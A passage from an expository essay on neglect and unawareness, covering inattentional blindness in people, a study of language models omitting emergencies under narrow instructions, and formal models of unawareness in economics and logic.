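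Low stakes can't fully explain why participants used the simpler rule. Each point was worth only a penny, so the rule cost a participant 4p a block, and some may have felt that a better one wasn't worth the effort. But people who saw every outcome played for the same stakes, and few of them were using a one-feature rule when the change came.

### A high average can hide a rare failure

An agent may neglect something without its overall score revealing the problem. In *May We Have Your Attention*, Goldenberg, Garcowski and Beer studied simulated agents that moved from side to side to catch two falling objects. Each agent had a narrow field of view and was controlled by a small artificial neural network. The researchers started with random networks, then repeatedly kept and altered the more successful ones for 9,000 generations.

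The best agent caught both objects in 99% of 100,000 random trials. But in one kind of trial, it caught the first object to land only 25% of the time and both objects only 20% of the time. In these trials, the object that starts farther away overtakes the nearer one while the two are too far apart for the agent to see both. When the agent could no longer keep both in view, it apparently followed the nearer one. This usually works, but in these trials the agent needs to consider which object is falling faster.

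Only 0.099% of trials are of this kind. Handling them perfectly would have raised the agent's overall success rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A thousand random trials would include about ten failures, and on average fewer than one of those would be of this kind. Goldenberg and colleagues found the pattern by sorting the trials into types and scoring each type separately.

The weakness probably survived because training hardly ever exposed it. The researchers estimate that an agent met at most about 305 different trials during its evolution, and that on average fewer than 0.27 of these were of the rare kind. So an agent had about a three in four chance of never meeting a rare trial.

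The task itself was not too hard, since a simpler agent caught both objects in 89% of the rare trials. But it did so in only 92% of trials overall, so if all failures are equally bad, the agent with the 99% score is clearly better. The simpler agent is better only if a failure in the rare trials is more than about 100 times as bad as any other.

Goldenberg and colleagues then evolved new agents with a single trial of the rare kind added early in training. On average, these agents did better on such trials than those trained in the usual way. The highest individual scores on the rare trials still came from the earlier group, which the researchers attribute to its larger size (sixteen agents of each network size, compared with four in the new group).

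## Omitting what the task did not ask for

The seaweed farmers learned over years to ignore the size of their pods, but an instruction can have the same effect within seconds. When the manager asks for ten temperatures, the inspector may hand in ten correct temperatures and never mention the puddle. In psychology, an attentional set is whatever a task or expectation leads an observer to treat as worth noticing, and the puddle is outside hers. She may not have noticed it, or she may have noticed it and left it out because nobody asked.

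### The gorilla in the basketball game

Inattentional blindness is psychologists' term for failing to report a visible but unexpected thing while attending to something else. In the 1970s, the psychologist Ulric Neisser and his colleagues laid a film of ball players in white shirts over a film of players in black shirts. Viewers pressed a key whenever the white team completed a pass, and they often missed a woman who walked through the scene with an umbrella. For years, other researchers attributed this to the transparent look of the overlapping films. *Gorillas in our midst* (Simons and Chabris, 1999) therefore added versions in which a single camera filmed both teams together. In the best-known version, a woman in a gorilla suit walks into the game, faces the camera, thumps her chest and leaves after nine seconds. Half of the viewers counting the white team's passes missed her, according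 to Noba's *Failures of Awareness*, an overview by Simons.

The viewers' task affected what they noticed. Those who counted the black team's passes were more likely to notice the gorilla, which was also black. Those who kept separate counts of bounced and thrown passes were less likely to notice it. *Gorillas in our midst* also reports that the gorilla's distance from the players viewers were watching made no apparent difference.

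*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of colour more precisely. In one experiment, people counted how often either the black or the white squares bounced off the sides of a box, and an extra shape crossed the box for five seconds. Of the people following squares of the same colour as the shape, 29% missed it, compared with 87% of those following the other colour.

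Being good at the task doesn't seem to help. In an experiment that Noba describes, some people could track objects at more than twice the speed others could, but they were no more likely to notice an unexpected object. Nearly 90% of people believe they would spot the gorilla, far more than actually do.

### The gorilla in the lung

Counting passes is an unfamiliar task, so *The invisible gorilla strikes again* (Drew, Vo and Wolfe, 2013) tested 24 radiologists on a familiar one. Each radiologist scrolled through the stacks of images that made up five patients' chest CT scans, searching for lung nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer. In the last patient's scan, the researchers hid a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of the average nodule, which faded in and out over five consecutive images.

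The researchers then asked each radiologist a series of questions, ending with whether they had seen a gorilla. Twenty of the 24, or 83%, had not. With so few people, the true rate could be anywhere from about 64% to 93%. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports that the radiologists spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images with the gorilla. It also reports that 12 of the 20 who missed it had looked directly at it, so those 12 can't have missed it because they were looking elsewhere.

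The gorilla was also visible. The Association for Psychological Science's *The (Really Scary) Invisible Gorilla* reports that all the radiologists saw it when the researchers showed them the image again. None of the untrained volunteers who did the same task reported it, so training may have helped a little. The radiologists' attentional set probably made the gorilla harder to notice, because they were looking for bright nodules and the gorilla was dark.

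Studies with real abnormalities are better evidence that doctors miss things that matter to their patients than studies in which radiologists miss a gorilla, which isn't a medical finding. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found five radiology studies, some of which used findings such as a large breast mass. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) cites a study in which eleven of twelve ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity in the eye after being asked to rule out melanoma.

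It is unclear whether expertise generally protects people from missing things. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* cites a study in which skilled basketball players noticed the gorilla in the game more often than novices did, but argues that expertise can also make people more likely to miss things. This may be because experts have a sharper idea of what they are looking for.

### Failing to see, to remember or to say

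Someone who says she didn't notice the gorilla may not have perceived it, which is the usual interpretation. She may also have seen it but forgotten it before she was asked ("inattentional amnesia"), or seen something without registering that it was new or noteworthy ("inattentional agnosia"). Or she may have suspected something was there but said no because she wasn't sure.

Nartker and colleagues tested how much people know about objects they deny noticing. They ran five online experiments with more than 25,000 people, each of whom saw an unexpected object at most once. In the first experiment, people judged which arm of a cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line also appeared near the left or right edge for a fifth of a second. The researchers asked whether people had noticed anything unusual, then told them about the line and asked which side it had been on. Of 374 people, 107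 said they had noticed nothing. Of those 107, 64% named the correct side, compared with the roughly 50% expected if they had all been guessing.

In three of the experiments, the researchers also asked some people the same questions when there had been no extra object. This let them separate how well people could detect an object from how willing they were to say yes. Let H be the proportion who said yes when there was an object and F the proportion who said yes when there wasn't. The function z converts a proportion into a distance along a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Sensitivity (d′) and bias (c) are then

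d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

In the largest experiment, an orange or green shape moved through the box of bouncing squares for several seconds. H was 71% and F was 7%, so d′ was 2.0 and c was 0.45. A positive c means people leaned towards saying no. If they had been equally ready to say yes and no, the same sensitivity would have given an H of 84% and an F of 16%. The share who denied noticing the shape would have fallen from 29% to 16%, but more would have claimed to see a shape that wasn't there.

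People may tend to answer no because they are unsure whether what they saw counts as unusual, or worry that a yes will suggest they weren't concentrating on the task. Earlier researchers often asked follow-up questions, but Nartker and colleagues point out that many of these were also yes-or-no, and that people may not want to take back their first answer.

In the largest experiment, the people who denied noticing anything knew very little about the object. Their sensitivity was 0.12 for colour and 0.23 for shape, or about 52% and 55% correct answers. With 2,339 such people, these results are unlikely to be luck. They did no better than chance at saying which side the object had been on.

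One reviewer for *eLife*, which published the reviews with replies from Nartker and colleagues, argued that the study had found only a modest error in the usual measure. In the first experiment, 39 of the 107 people who denied noticing the line chose the wrong side, so about 39 of the 68 who chose the right side must have done so by luck. That leaves about 29 who knew. If they count as having noticed, the rate of inattentional blindness falls from 29% to 21%. The same calculation for the other experiments lowers the rate by less than five percentage points, except on a colour question that Nartker and colleagues agreed was flawed.

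Nartker and colleagues replied that this calculation assumes each person saw either the whole line or nothing. Perhaps all 107 instead had faint evidence that pointed to the correct side more often than not. Either account could produce 64% correct answers, and the score alone can't distinguish them because each person answered only once.

The reviewer also questioned a result about confidence. In the third experiment, 204 people said they were highly confident that they had noticed nothing, but as a group they named the side the line had been on correctly more often than chance. Of these, 18 were also highly confident about the side, and 14 of the 18 were right. The reviewer thought the 18 had probably misread the scale. Nartker and colleagues replied that someone can be sure there was nothing and also sure that, if there was something, it was on the left. They added that people who had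 noticed the line showed little sign of misreading the same scale.

The published sensitivity implies that roughly 120 of the 204 were right, so leaving out the 18 would give about 106 out of 186, or 57%, which is close to what guessing could produce. The 601 people who were slightly less confident that they had seen nothing did no better than chance. This is odd, because they should have done better than the most confident group if confidence tracked how much people had seen. The result is therefore weak evidence that even the people most confident they had seen nothing did see something.

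Another reviewer suggested that the correct answers might come from unconscious processing. Nartker and colleagues agree that this is possible and call their claim about awareness tentative. Their main finding, that people who deny noticing an object have some information about it, doesn't depend on whether that information was conscious.

That information would rarely have helped people act while the object was there. They answered only after the researchers had told them there was, or might have been, an extra object, and even then those in the largest experiment were right only slightly more often than chance. A few people probably saw the object and decided not to mention it, so they had no blind spot for it. The others failed to take it into account, whether or not some trace of it remained. Nobody asked the radiologists which lung the gorilla was in, so it is unknown how much they could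 have reported.

### Giving a language model a narrow task

Shin tested whether AI models also leave things out when they have a narrow task. Each model received the same input under an open instruction and under a narrow one. For each input, let R be 1 if the model reports the important finding and 0 if it doesn't. The gap is

R_open − R_task,

averaged over the inputs for which R_open is 1. The average is therefore the share of findings that the model reported under the open instruction but left out under the narrow one.

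Counting only findings that the model reported when asked openly excludes those it can't recognise at all, but it can also make chance look like an effect. A model that mentions a finding 80% of the time under either instruction would have a gap of 0.2, even though the instruction made no difference. Ruling this out requires also counting the findings that the model mentioned only under the narrow instruction. Shin's statistical tests do this, and a detailed breakdown of the image results contains no such findings.

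The main test used 64 written descriptions of chest scans. Each described a lung nodule and an emergency such as a tension pneumothorax, in which air trapped in the chest compresses the lungs and heart. Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic mentioned almost every emergency when told to report all clinically significant findings. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, OpenAI's GPT-4o mentioned 8% of the emergencies and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned 53%. When told to report only the nodule and mention nothing else, all four models left out every emergency.

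The models left out less in a similar driving test. When asked for the status of the vehicle in front, they also mentioned between 58% and 97% of hazards such as a child entering the road. Shin suggests that these hazards were more conspicuous than the medical ones.

In a test closer to the gorilla experiments, Shin placed a small star or a faint disc on chest images. The models had to either count the pairs of ribs or describe everything visible, including anything unexpected or artificial.

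| Model | Emergency mentioned in nodule work-up | Star mentioned while counting ribs | Star mentioned when describing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 0% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 0% | 96% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | 50% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 54% | 88% |

The open instruction in this test asked for the kind of thing Shin had added, so it was not neutral. It also encouraged false reports. GPT-4o claimed to see an artificial object in 36% of the pictures that had none, though it did so far more often when there was one. The results show that the models could report the star when asked for something like it, but not that they would have mentioned it without a hint.

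Another test varied the number of questions about the nodule. When asked only for an open analysis, the models always mentioned the emergency. With one question, they almost never did, and their average answer shrank from 1,770 characters to 189. With three questions, the average rose to 1,046 characters, and Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned the emergency 88% of the time. Shin concludes that the omissions depend on output scope, meaning how much the model sets out to report. Length can't be the whole explanation, since the OpenAI models never mentioned the emergency even in their longer answers to three questions. A better test would separate length from scope by asking for a long report on the nodule alone and a short report on everything.

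Shin also gave 24 of the written cases to three larger models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned at most 9% of the emergencies under either narrow instruction, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mentioned none. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned between 83% and 96%. It still mentioned 96% when it was forbidden to include any other finding or safety warning and told that doing so would count as a failure.

Shin attributes these differences mainly to model family. However, when told to report only the nodule, the two smaller Anthropic models mentioned no emergencies, so Anthropic's models differed from each other as much as any two companies' models did. Something specific to Opus 4.8 may explain its results.

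The figure for GPT-5 is also less certain than it looks. The model often used up its output limit on reasoning and returned an empty answer, which left only nine valid comparisons for the nodule work-up and 21 for the stricter instruction. A model that mentioned a quarter of emergencies would still have about a 7.5% chance of mentioning none in nine cases. The missing answers may also differ from the others, because the model reasoned longest in those cases.

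The study is a preprint by a single author, who built the cases from a small number of templates. Two AI models judged the answers. Shin spot-checked their judgments, but no doctors reviewed them independently. Both judges were also among the models tested, although excluding Claude Haiku 4.5's judgments of its own answers barely changed the results. In the main tests, the judges read only the first 1,500 characters of each answer. When Shin repeated the nodule work-up three weeks later and had the judges read whole answers, the two OpenAI models mentioned about 20% of the emergencies instead of 8% or 9%. The judges may have missed emergencies mentioned near the end of long answers, or the models may have changed in the meantime.

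These problems make the exact percentages unreliable, but they are unlikely to explain a fall from nearly 100% to 20%. It is less clear how often this would happen with real scans. In a small trial with real chest X-rays, a model that had reported an enlarged heart under the open instruction left it out when counting ribs, but the judges disagreed too often for a reliable measurement of the effect.

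### Is the model only obeying?

A model asked only about a nodule is doing what it was told when it leaves out other findings. Shin argues that the same is true of people, who miss the gorilla because the experimenter asked them to count passes. Following the instruction is how the attentional set arises, so obedience is not a rival explanation.

This reply shows that an omission that follows from an instruction can resemble inattentional blindness, but not that the two are the same kind of failure. The people counting passes were free to mention the gorilla, and when the experimenter asked about it directly, many said they hadn't seen it. Shin's models did not get a similar question after finishing their task. An equivalent question would be hard to ask, because a model can usually examine the picture again before it answers, like the radiologists who saw the scan a second time. If the experimenter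 removed the picture from the conversation, the model could rely only on its own written answer.

The objection is strongest for the instruction to mention nothing but the nodule, because a person who followed it would leave out the emergency even if she had noticed it. The request for a detailed work-up is better evidence because it didn't forbid mentioning other findings. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* says that radiologists are typically expected to report findings that were not the purpose of the scan, so a radiologist who received this request would normally mention a collapsed lung. Radiologists have some reason to leave out minor findings, since many need no treatment and cause needless worry, but that reason doesn't apply to emergencies.

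An omission reveals a blind spot only if the model never considered the emergency. GPT-5 may have considered it and decided that the request ruled it out, or it may never have considered it, and its report would be the same in both cases. Claude Opus 4.8 evidently considered it, since it wrote that it couldn't ethically ignore the finding despite the request to cover only the nodule. Records of the other models' reasoning might help show whether they considered it, though a model may not write down everything that affects its answer.

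A harder task also affects people and models differently. People who keep two counts are less likely to notice the gorilla, which suggests that the task uses up a limited capacity. When Shin asked more questions about the nodule, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from never mentioning the emergency to mentioning it 88% of the time. Shin accepts that the mechanisms probably differ, and thinks the instruction limits what the models report more than what they can perceive. Making the task easier may therefore help a person without helping a model.

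The analogy between people and models still holds for a reader who sees only the finished report. In both cases, the task affects what gets reported, and doing the task well doesn't show that nothing was left out. In the repeated test, GPT-4o completed the nodule work-up in 88% of cases and left out the emergency in 80%.

### Tests of inability and tests of omission

Other recent tests also find that AI models miss things, but many measure a different failure. AbsenceBench (Fu et al., 2025) removes pieces of text and asks models what is missing. As Shin points out, the question is direct, so a failure shows that the model can't find the gap, not that a narrower task led it to leave something out. The same is true of tests that ask directly about an obvious feature of a picture.

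Limited capacity can also make an agent unable to notice an event. *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating* describes an artificial neural network that had to find which of several striped patches had changed its orientation. The more patches there were, the worse it did. This resembles the effect of a demanding task on people, but detecting the change was the network's task.

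*Hidden in Plain Sight*, a 2025 study by Yan and colleagues, comes closer to measuring omission. It tested models on requests with hidden problems, such as a reference to an object that wasn't in the picture. According to Shin, the models tended to carry out the request without mentioning the problem, but could recognise it when asked explicitly. However, these problems were in the requests, whereas Shin's emergencies were in the material the model had to examine.

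Some results don't show whether a model couldn't identify relevant information or left it out because the task didn't ask for it. In MixRea, a 2026 test by Cai and colleagues, models answering multiple-choice questions miss subtle clues in the context. Shin notes that the test doesn't first check whether a model can report each clue, so a wrong answer may mean that the model couldn't recognise the clue or that the question led the model to ignore it. Shin also cites a 2026 study by Draelos and colleagues, in which chatbots answering patients' questions left out information that doctors considered critical. Asking the same chatbots directly about the missing information would show whether they had it.

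The same comparison would work for agents that carry out longer tasks. The log-reading agents that Yakushev and colleagues tested had instructions to monitor only the use of resources such as memory. A researcher could add signs of a break-in to the logs and run each agent twice, once with those instructions and once with a request to report anything that looks wrong. If an agent consistently reported the break-in only on the second run, over many logs, the original instructions would be the likely cause of the omission. If it missed the break-in both times, the researcher would learn nothing from the comparison, because the agent might be unable to recognise a break-in at all.

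## Lacking the concept: what an agent can know of its own unawareness

An inspector who has never thought that a certain type of valve can leak will miss the leak even when her manager asks her to report anything that looks wrong. Unawareness, in this sense, is the lack of any conception of an event. Economists and logicians first tried to describe it with the usual formal models of knowledge, but three economists later proved that, under some natural assumptions, those models cannot represent it.

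### Risk, ambiguity and unawareness

In *Unawareness*, Schipper (2014) explains the idea by extending a distinction drawn by the economist Frank Knight. Under risk, the inspector can list everything relevant that might happen and give each possibility a probability. Under ambiguity, she has the full list but struggles to assign the probabilities. Under unawareness, something is missing from the list. She can reduce ambiguity about leaks by collecting data on them, but only if she has thought of leaks.

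*Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) uses an example from the economist Oliver Hart, who was having a house built and did not foresee that city regulations might rule out the driveway he wanted. Hart didn't know about the regulations and didn't know that he didn't know. Someone who wonders about the regulations knows that he doesn't know what they allow, so he can call the city.

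People also use "aware" more loosely. Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, distinguish three meanings: attending to something, having the concepts needed to think of it, and being able to process it. In a Sherlock Holmes story, a police inspector doesn't attend to the fact that a dog did nothing in the night, although he has every concept he needs to think of it. A doctor in the 1940s had no concept of AIDS. Some assumptions about awareness are more convincing for one meaning than for another.

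### Describing what an agent knows

In the usual model, a state is a complete description of one way the world might be, and S is the set of all states. An event E is the set of states in which it happens, and ¬E is the set of all other states. K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows that E has happened, and U(E) is the set in which it is unaware of E. Because K(E) and U(E) are events, the agent can also know or be unaware of them. For example, K¬K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows that it doesn't know E.

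Dekel and colleagues illustrate this by adapting the story of the silent dog, adding a cat and focusing on Holmes's assistant, Watson. In state a, a man breaks in and the dog barks. In state b, a strange dog gets in and the cat howls. In state c, nobody comes and both animals are quiet. Watson can tell what happened from a bark or a howl, but he draws no conclusion from silence, so in state c he still considers all three states possible. He knows that an event has happened if it happens in every state he considers possible.

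Watson knows that a man broke in only in state a, so K({a}) = {a}, and he doesn't know it in b or c. In state b he has heard the cat, so he knows that he doesn't know of a human intruder. In state c he doesn't know of one, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know. The economists Salvatore Modica and Aldo Rustichini had proposed in 1994 to define unawareness in this way:

U(E) = ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E),

where ∩ picks out the states that belong to both sets. By this definition, Watson is unaware of a human intruder in state c and in no other state, so U({a}) = {c}.

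Strangely, the definition implies that in state c Watson is unaware of a human intruder but aware of the possibility that he is unaware of one. That possibility is the event {c}. He never knows {c}, because whenever c is the true state he considers the other two possible as well. "Watson doesn't know {c}" is therefore true in every state, and he knows anything that is true in every state. So he knows that he doesn't know {c}, which makes him aware of {c}.

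### The impossibility theorem

Dekel and colleagues proved that the problem extends beyond this story and Modica and Rustichini's definition. Schipper gives a short version of their theorem with four assumptions. In the table, ⊆ means that every state in the first set is also in the second, and ∅ is the empty set.

| Assumption | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E) | An agent unaware of an event doesn't know it, and doesn't know that it doesn't know it. |
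| KU-introspection | KU(E) = ∅ | An agent never knows that it is unaware of a particular event. |
| AU-reflection | U(E) ⊆ UU(E) | An agent unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it. |
| Necessitation | K(S) = S | An agent always knows whatever is true in every state. |

Let E be the event that a valve leaks, and take any state in which the inspector is unaware of E.

1. By AU-reflection, she is also unaware of her unawareness: U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)).
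2. Plausibility applies to every event, including U(E). She therefore doesn't know that she doesn't know U(E): U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K¬K(U(E)).
3. By KU-introspection, she never knows U(E), so "she doesn't know U(E)" is true in every state. In symbols, ¬K(U(E)) = S, and the set on the right of line 2 is ¬K(S).
4. By necessitation, she knows S in every state, so ¬K(S) = ∅.

U(E) is therefore empty, so there is no state in which she is unaware of the leak. Since E could have been any event, the same holds for every event.

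The third and fourth lines show where the model attributes too much knowledge to her. The sentence "I don't know that I am unaware of the leak" is true in every state, so in the model she knows it, but she couldn't think it without the concept of a leak.

Weakening necessitation doesn't help much. Suppose the inspector need not know everything that is true in all states, but does know whatever follows from what she knows. Dekel and colleagues prove that if she is then unaware of anything, she knows nothing. If instead she only has to recognise truisms about things she is aware of, such as "if the motor is hot, it is hot", then being unaware of anything means she is unaware of everything.

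They trace the problem to two features of the usual model. First, each state describes the world completely, but the same states also have to represent what the agent has in mind. Second, the model treats two sentences as the same event if they are true in the same states, which they call event sufficiency. An agent that knows one must therefore know the other, and an agent that is aware of one must be aware of the other.

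### Adding a list or shrinking the states

Schipper compares the remedies using a firm worth $100 a share. The owner realises that a lawsuit might lower this value by $20, which has never occurred to the buyer. The buyer realises that an innovation might raise it by $20, which has never occurred to the owner. Neither knows whether the event they have in mind will happen, but each knows that the other is unaware of it.

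The computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern published one remedy in 1988, ten years before the theorem. They keep the four complete states (with or without the lawsuit, and with or without the innovation). They also give each agent a list of the sentences it is aware of. The owner's list contains every sentence built from "there is a lawsuit", and the buyer's contains every sentence built from "there is an innovation". An agent explicitly knows a sentence only if it is on the agent's list and true in every state the agent can't rule out. "The buyer doesn't know that she is unaware of the lawsuit" is true in all four states, but it mentions the lawsuit, so it isn't on her list and she doesn't explicitly know it. This blocks the fourth line of the proof, because necessitation no longer holds for explicit knowledge. It also gives up event sufficiency, since two sentences can be true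 in the same states when only one is on the list.

Schipper objects that the model also gives agents "implicit" knowledge of sentences that aren't on their lists, as if Newton had known the theory of relativity without being aware of it. He concedes that this criticism is a little unfair, because Fagin and Halpern were working on the broader problem of agents who don't see all the consequences of what they know. The model also describes the situation only from outside, so if somebody showed it to the buyer, she would learn about the lawsuit from the diagram. This is not a drawback for an overseer who wants to describe somebody else's gaps.

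In 2006 Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Schipper instead gave up the assumption that every state is complete. Their model of the firm has four sets of states, arranged in a lattice from the most detailed to the least. The most detailed set covers both the lawsuit and the innovation, two less detailed sets cover one each, and the least detailed set covers neither. The owner considers only the two states in the set that covers just the lawsuit, one with a lawsuit and one without. He believes the buyer reasons within the least detailed set.

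In the lattice model, every event comes with the vocabulary needed to express it. The buyer can't know that she is unaware of the lawsuit, so "the buyer doesn't know that she is unaware of the lawsuit" is trivially true, but it now involves the concept of a lawsuit, and she can't entertain it. The proof therefore stops at the third line. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (Holliday, 2024) reports that the lattice model violates KU-introspection as literally stated, though its defenders say it preserves the principle's intent. The drawback is that events no longer obey some ordinary rules of logic. For example, "E and (E or F)" is normally the same event as E, but in the lattice model it may not be, because F can add vocabulary.

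The example also shows how unawareness can change what people do. Suppose the lawsuit and the innovation each have an even chance. The owner thinks a share is worth $90 on average and the buyer thinks it is worth $110, so both are happy to trade at $100. Normally a buyer should ask why the owner is willing to sell, and economists have proved that, under standard assumptions, differences in information alone can't lead two rational people to trade. Here, though, the buyer has no reason to be suspicious, because she believes the owner has thought of neither event and values a share at $100. An offer of $105 would be harder for the owner to explain, and might make him wonder what he has missed.

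A seller can exploit this kind of unawareness by saying nothing. Schipper describes a 2014 model by Li, Peitz and Zhao in which two competing firms know about a possible harmful effect of their products. If customers had the effect in mind, they could treat a firm's silence about it as a bad sign. Customers who have never thought of it infer nothing from the silence, and both firms may keep quiet if raising the subject would shrink the market.

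### Keeping complete states

Fritz and Lederman defend the usual model by distinguishing two kinds of state. "Real" states represent the situations the modeler wants to describe, while other states may be included only to represent what an agent can't rule out. For example, an economist studying rational people who doubt each other's rationality must include states in which those people are irrational, without predicting that anyone will be. Dekel and colleagues required their assumptions to hold in every state, but their arguments support those assumptions only in the real states.

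The proof fails if the assumptions about unawareness apply only to real states. Fritz and Lederman build a model with three states, one of them real, in which the agent is unaware of an event, all the assumptions hold in the real state, and necessitation holds in every state. But the agent can't rule out a state in which it knows exactly what it is unaware of, and it is hard to say what that state represents from the agent's point of view. Fritz and Lederman reply that it doesn't have to represent anything, since it is used only to specify what the agent knows in the real state.

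They also prove a new impossibility theorem that applies even to a single real state. It assumes that an agent aware of "not E" is always aware of E, and that an agent aware of "E and F" is always aware of both parts. If T is an event that is true in every state, then in the usual model E is the same event as "E and T". An agent aware of E is therefore aware of T, and so also of "not T", which is true in no state. But "not T" is the same event as "not T, and F", whatever F is, so an agent that is aware of any event is aware of every event.

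Fritz and Lederman respond that, for some important kinds of awareness, being aware of a combined event doesn't require being aware of its parts. Holliday agrees and gives an example from game theory. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so "Ann and Bob will play a Nash equilibrium" is the same event as "Ann and Bob will play a Nash equilibrium and a correlated equilibrium". A student can think about this event without having heard of correlated equilibria. She couldn't understand the longer sentence, but the event is only a set of possibilities, however it is described.

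### Giving up part of plausibility

Holliday uses this distinction between events and sentences to reject half of the plausibility assumption. His model contains partial possibilities, which leave some questions open. An agent is aware of an event if, from any possibility it can entertain, it can also entertain the most general ways of settling whether the event happens. In his version of the Watson story, one possibility leaves open whether the dog barks, and two more detailed ones settle it, one with the dog barking and one without. When the dog is silent, Watson can entertain only the first possibility, so he doesn't meet this condition for the barking.

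Watson never knows that he is unaware of the barking, so the event that he doesn't know this includes every possibility. That makes it the same event as "it is raining or it isn't", which he knows. He therefore knows that he doesn't know of his unawareness, though he couldn't put it in those words. Holliday compares him to a student who can think of 12 without thinking of 144, even though 12 is the square root of 144.

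If Holliday is right, the second line of the proof is a mistake because it applies plausibility to U(E), an event nobody can know about themselves, and plausibility fails for such events. He limits the second half of plausibility to events that the agent knows in at least one possibility, and shows that unawareness is then compatible with the other assumptions. The argument is convincing if knowledge depends only on which possibilities an agent can rule out. It is less useful to a manager who wants to know what an inspector could write in a log, because a log consists of sentences.

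Of the four assumptions, AU-reflection has had the least attention here, though Holliday mentions a 2021 paper by Fukuda that studies models without it. KU-introspection has the strongest support, because an agent that knew it was unaware of a leak would have the leak in mind, and so would be aware of it. Each of the four remedies preserves this point for the situations it is meant to describe, even the lattice model, which changes the formula.

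### The overconfident investor

Under Plausibility, an agent who is unaware of something doesn't know it and doesn't know that he doesn't know it. Modica and Rustichini's definition adds the converse, that any agent who lacks both pieces of knowledge is unaware. Holliday's counterexample to the converse is an investor who believes he knows that a firm is profitable, when the firm is losing money and hiding it by fraud. He doesn't know that the firm is profitable, because it isn't. He also doesn't know that he doesn't know, because he thinks he does. By the definition he is unaware of the firm's profitability, even though he is thinking about it.

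The investor may instead be unaware of the fraud. If he had thought of this type of fraud, he might have realised that none of his checks ruled it out. His overconfidence about one event can therefore be a symptom of unawareness of another, but the definition misidentifies which event he is unaware of.

Holliday also proves that no other definition of awareness in terms of knowledge and belief will work. He describes two agents who know and believe the same events, all of them trivial. One is aware of every event but has no opinion about the nontrivial ones, while the other is aware of only the trivial ones. An overseer with a complete record of what the agents know and believe could not tell which is which, and would need other evidence, such as the questions they ask.

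### Believing that one was paying attention

People can also miss an event they have a concept for, and then become sure that it didn't happen. Belardinelli and Bolander (2023), in *Attention! Dynamic Epistemic Logic Models of (In)attentive Agents*, describe this with a logic of how beliefs change when something happens. An earlier version from 2016 allowed an agent to attend either to everything or to nothing. In theirs, an agent can attend to some facts and not others, and can be wrong about which. If h_a g means that agent a attends to whether g is true, and B_a means that a believes something, then an agent that is wrong in this way satisfies

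B_a h_a g ∧ ¬h_a g,

where ∧ means "and". The agent believes it is attending to g, but it isn't.

In their example, Ann and Bob watch the gorilla film. Bob has seen it before, so he knows it contains 15 passes and a gorilla. Ann knows neither fact and believes she will notice everything, but Bob knows she will attend only to the passes. Before the film, Ann considers four possibilities, since there may or may not be 15 passes and there may or may not be a gorilla. In all four, she believes she is attending to both questions.

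By the first rule of the logic, Ann learns the facts she attends to, so afterwards she knows that there were 15 passes. In the simpler version, her beliefs about the gorilla don't change, and she still considers it possible that there was one and possible that there wasn't. But people who miss something often believe that it didn't happen, so Belardinelli and Bolander also let an agent fill in what it failed to attend to with a default value. If Ann's default is that there is no gorilla, she ends up believing that there were 15 passes and no gorilla, even though she was unsure about the gorilla before the film.

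Ann's mistake about her own attention helps explain why such a default can seem reasonable to her. Suppose she thinks she would notice a gorilla with probability r. If she notices none, she should multiply the odds that there was one by 1 − r. If r is 0.9, the odds fall to a tenth of what they were. But if people like her notice a gorilla only half the time, the odds should only halve. The more she overrates her attention, the more strongly noticing no gorilla will seem to her to show that there wasn't one.

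Ann ends up with a false belief, whereas an agent with no concept of a gorilla would have no belief about gorillas. A questioner can't easily tell the two apart, since both may answer no once they have heard the word "gorilla".

Bob can predict Ann's error because he knows what she isn't attending to. Belardinelli and Bolander suggest that a robot on a rescue team could reason the same way, so that it doesn't assume a human colleague has noticed a danger.

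*A Logic of General Attention Using Edge-Conditioned Event Models* (Belardinelli, Bolander and Watzl, 2025) extends the logic so that agents can attend to any statement, including statements about what others believe or attend to. The 2023 version could describe someone on a hiring committee who reads only the research section of each CV. The new version can also describe someone who listens to what one candidate says about a topic but ignores another candidate on the same topic. Its models are also much smaller than the earlier ones, which grew exponentially with the number of agents and of facts revealed, making larger examples impractical.

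In one of their examples, an AI agent checks Ann's review of a job application. Ann believes she will attend to every part of the CV, but she attends to the applicant's publications and neglects the applicant's contributions to diversity. The AI agent has read the whole CV and knows that Ann overrates her attention, but doesn't know what she will neglect. The example is worked out in logic and doesn't test whether a real AI system could find such a bias. It also assumes that the AI agent attends to everything relevant, which no bounded overseer can guarantee.

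### Knowing that something is missing

An agent cannot know that it is unaware of this particular event, but it can know or believe that there is *some* event it is unaware of. In symbols, with p standing for any event,

K∃p U(p) is possible, but ∃p KU(p) is not.

The first formula means "the agent knows that there is something it is unaware of", and the second means "there is something that the agent knows it is unaware of". The inspector can sensibly say "there are faults I've never thought of", but she can't truthfully say "it has never occurred to me that this valve might leak", because the possibility has occurred to her by the time she says it.

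The restriction applies only to her own present state of mind. She can know that until yesterday she had never thought of leaking valves. Another person can know exactly what she is unaware of now, just as the owner of the firm knows that the buyer has never thought of the lawsuit.

She can even refer to what she is missing if she has a description of it. Without having read page 40 of the manual, she may know that it describes a fault she has never thought of. She then knows where to look, but not what the fault is. This weakens the argument for AU-reflection a little, because in a sense she is aware of being unaware of that fault. AU-reflection is safe only if being aware of an event requires more than having a label for it.

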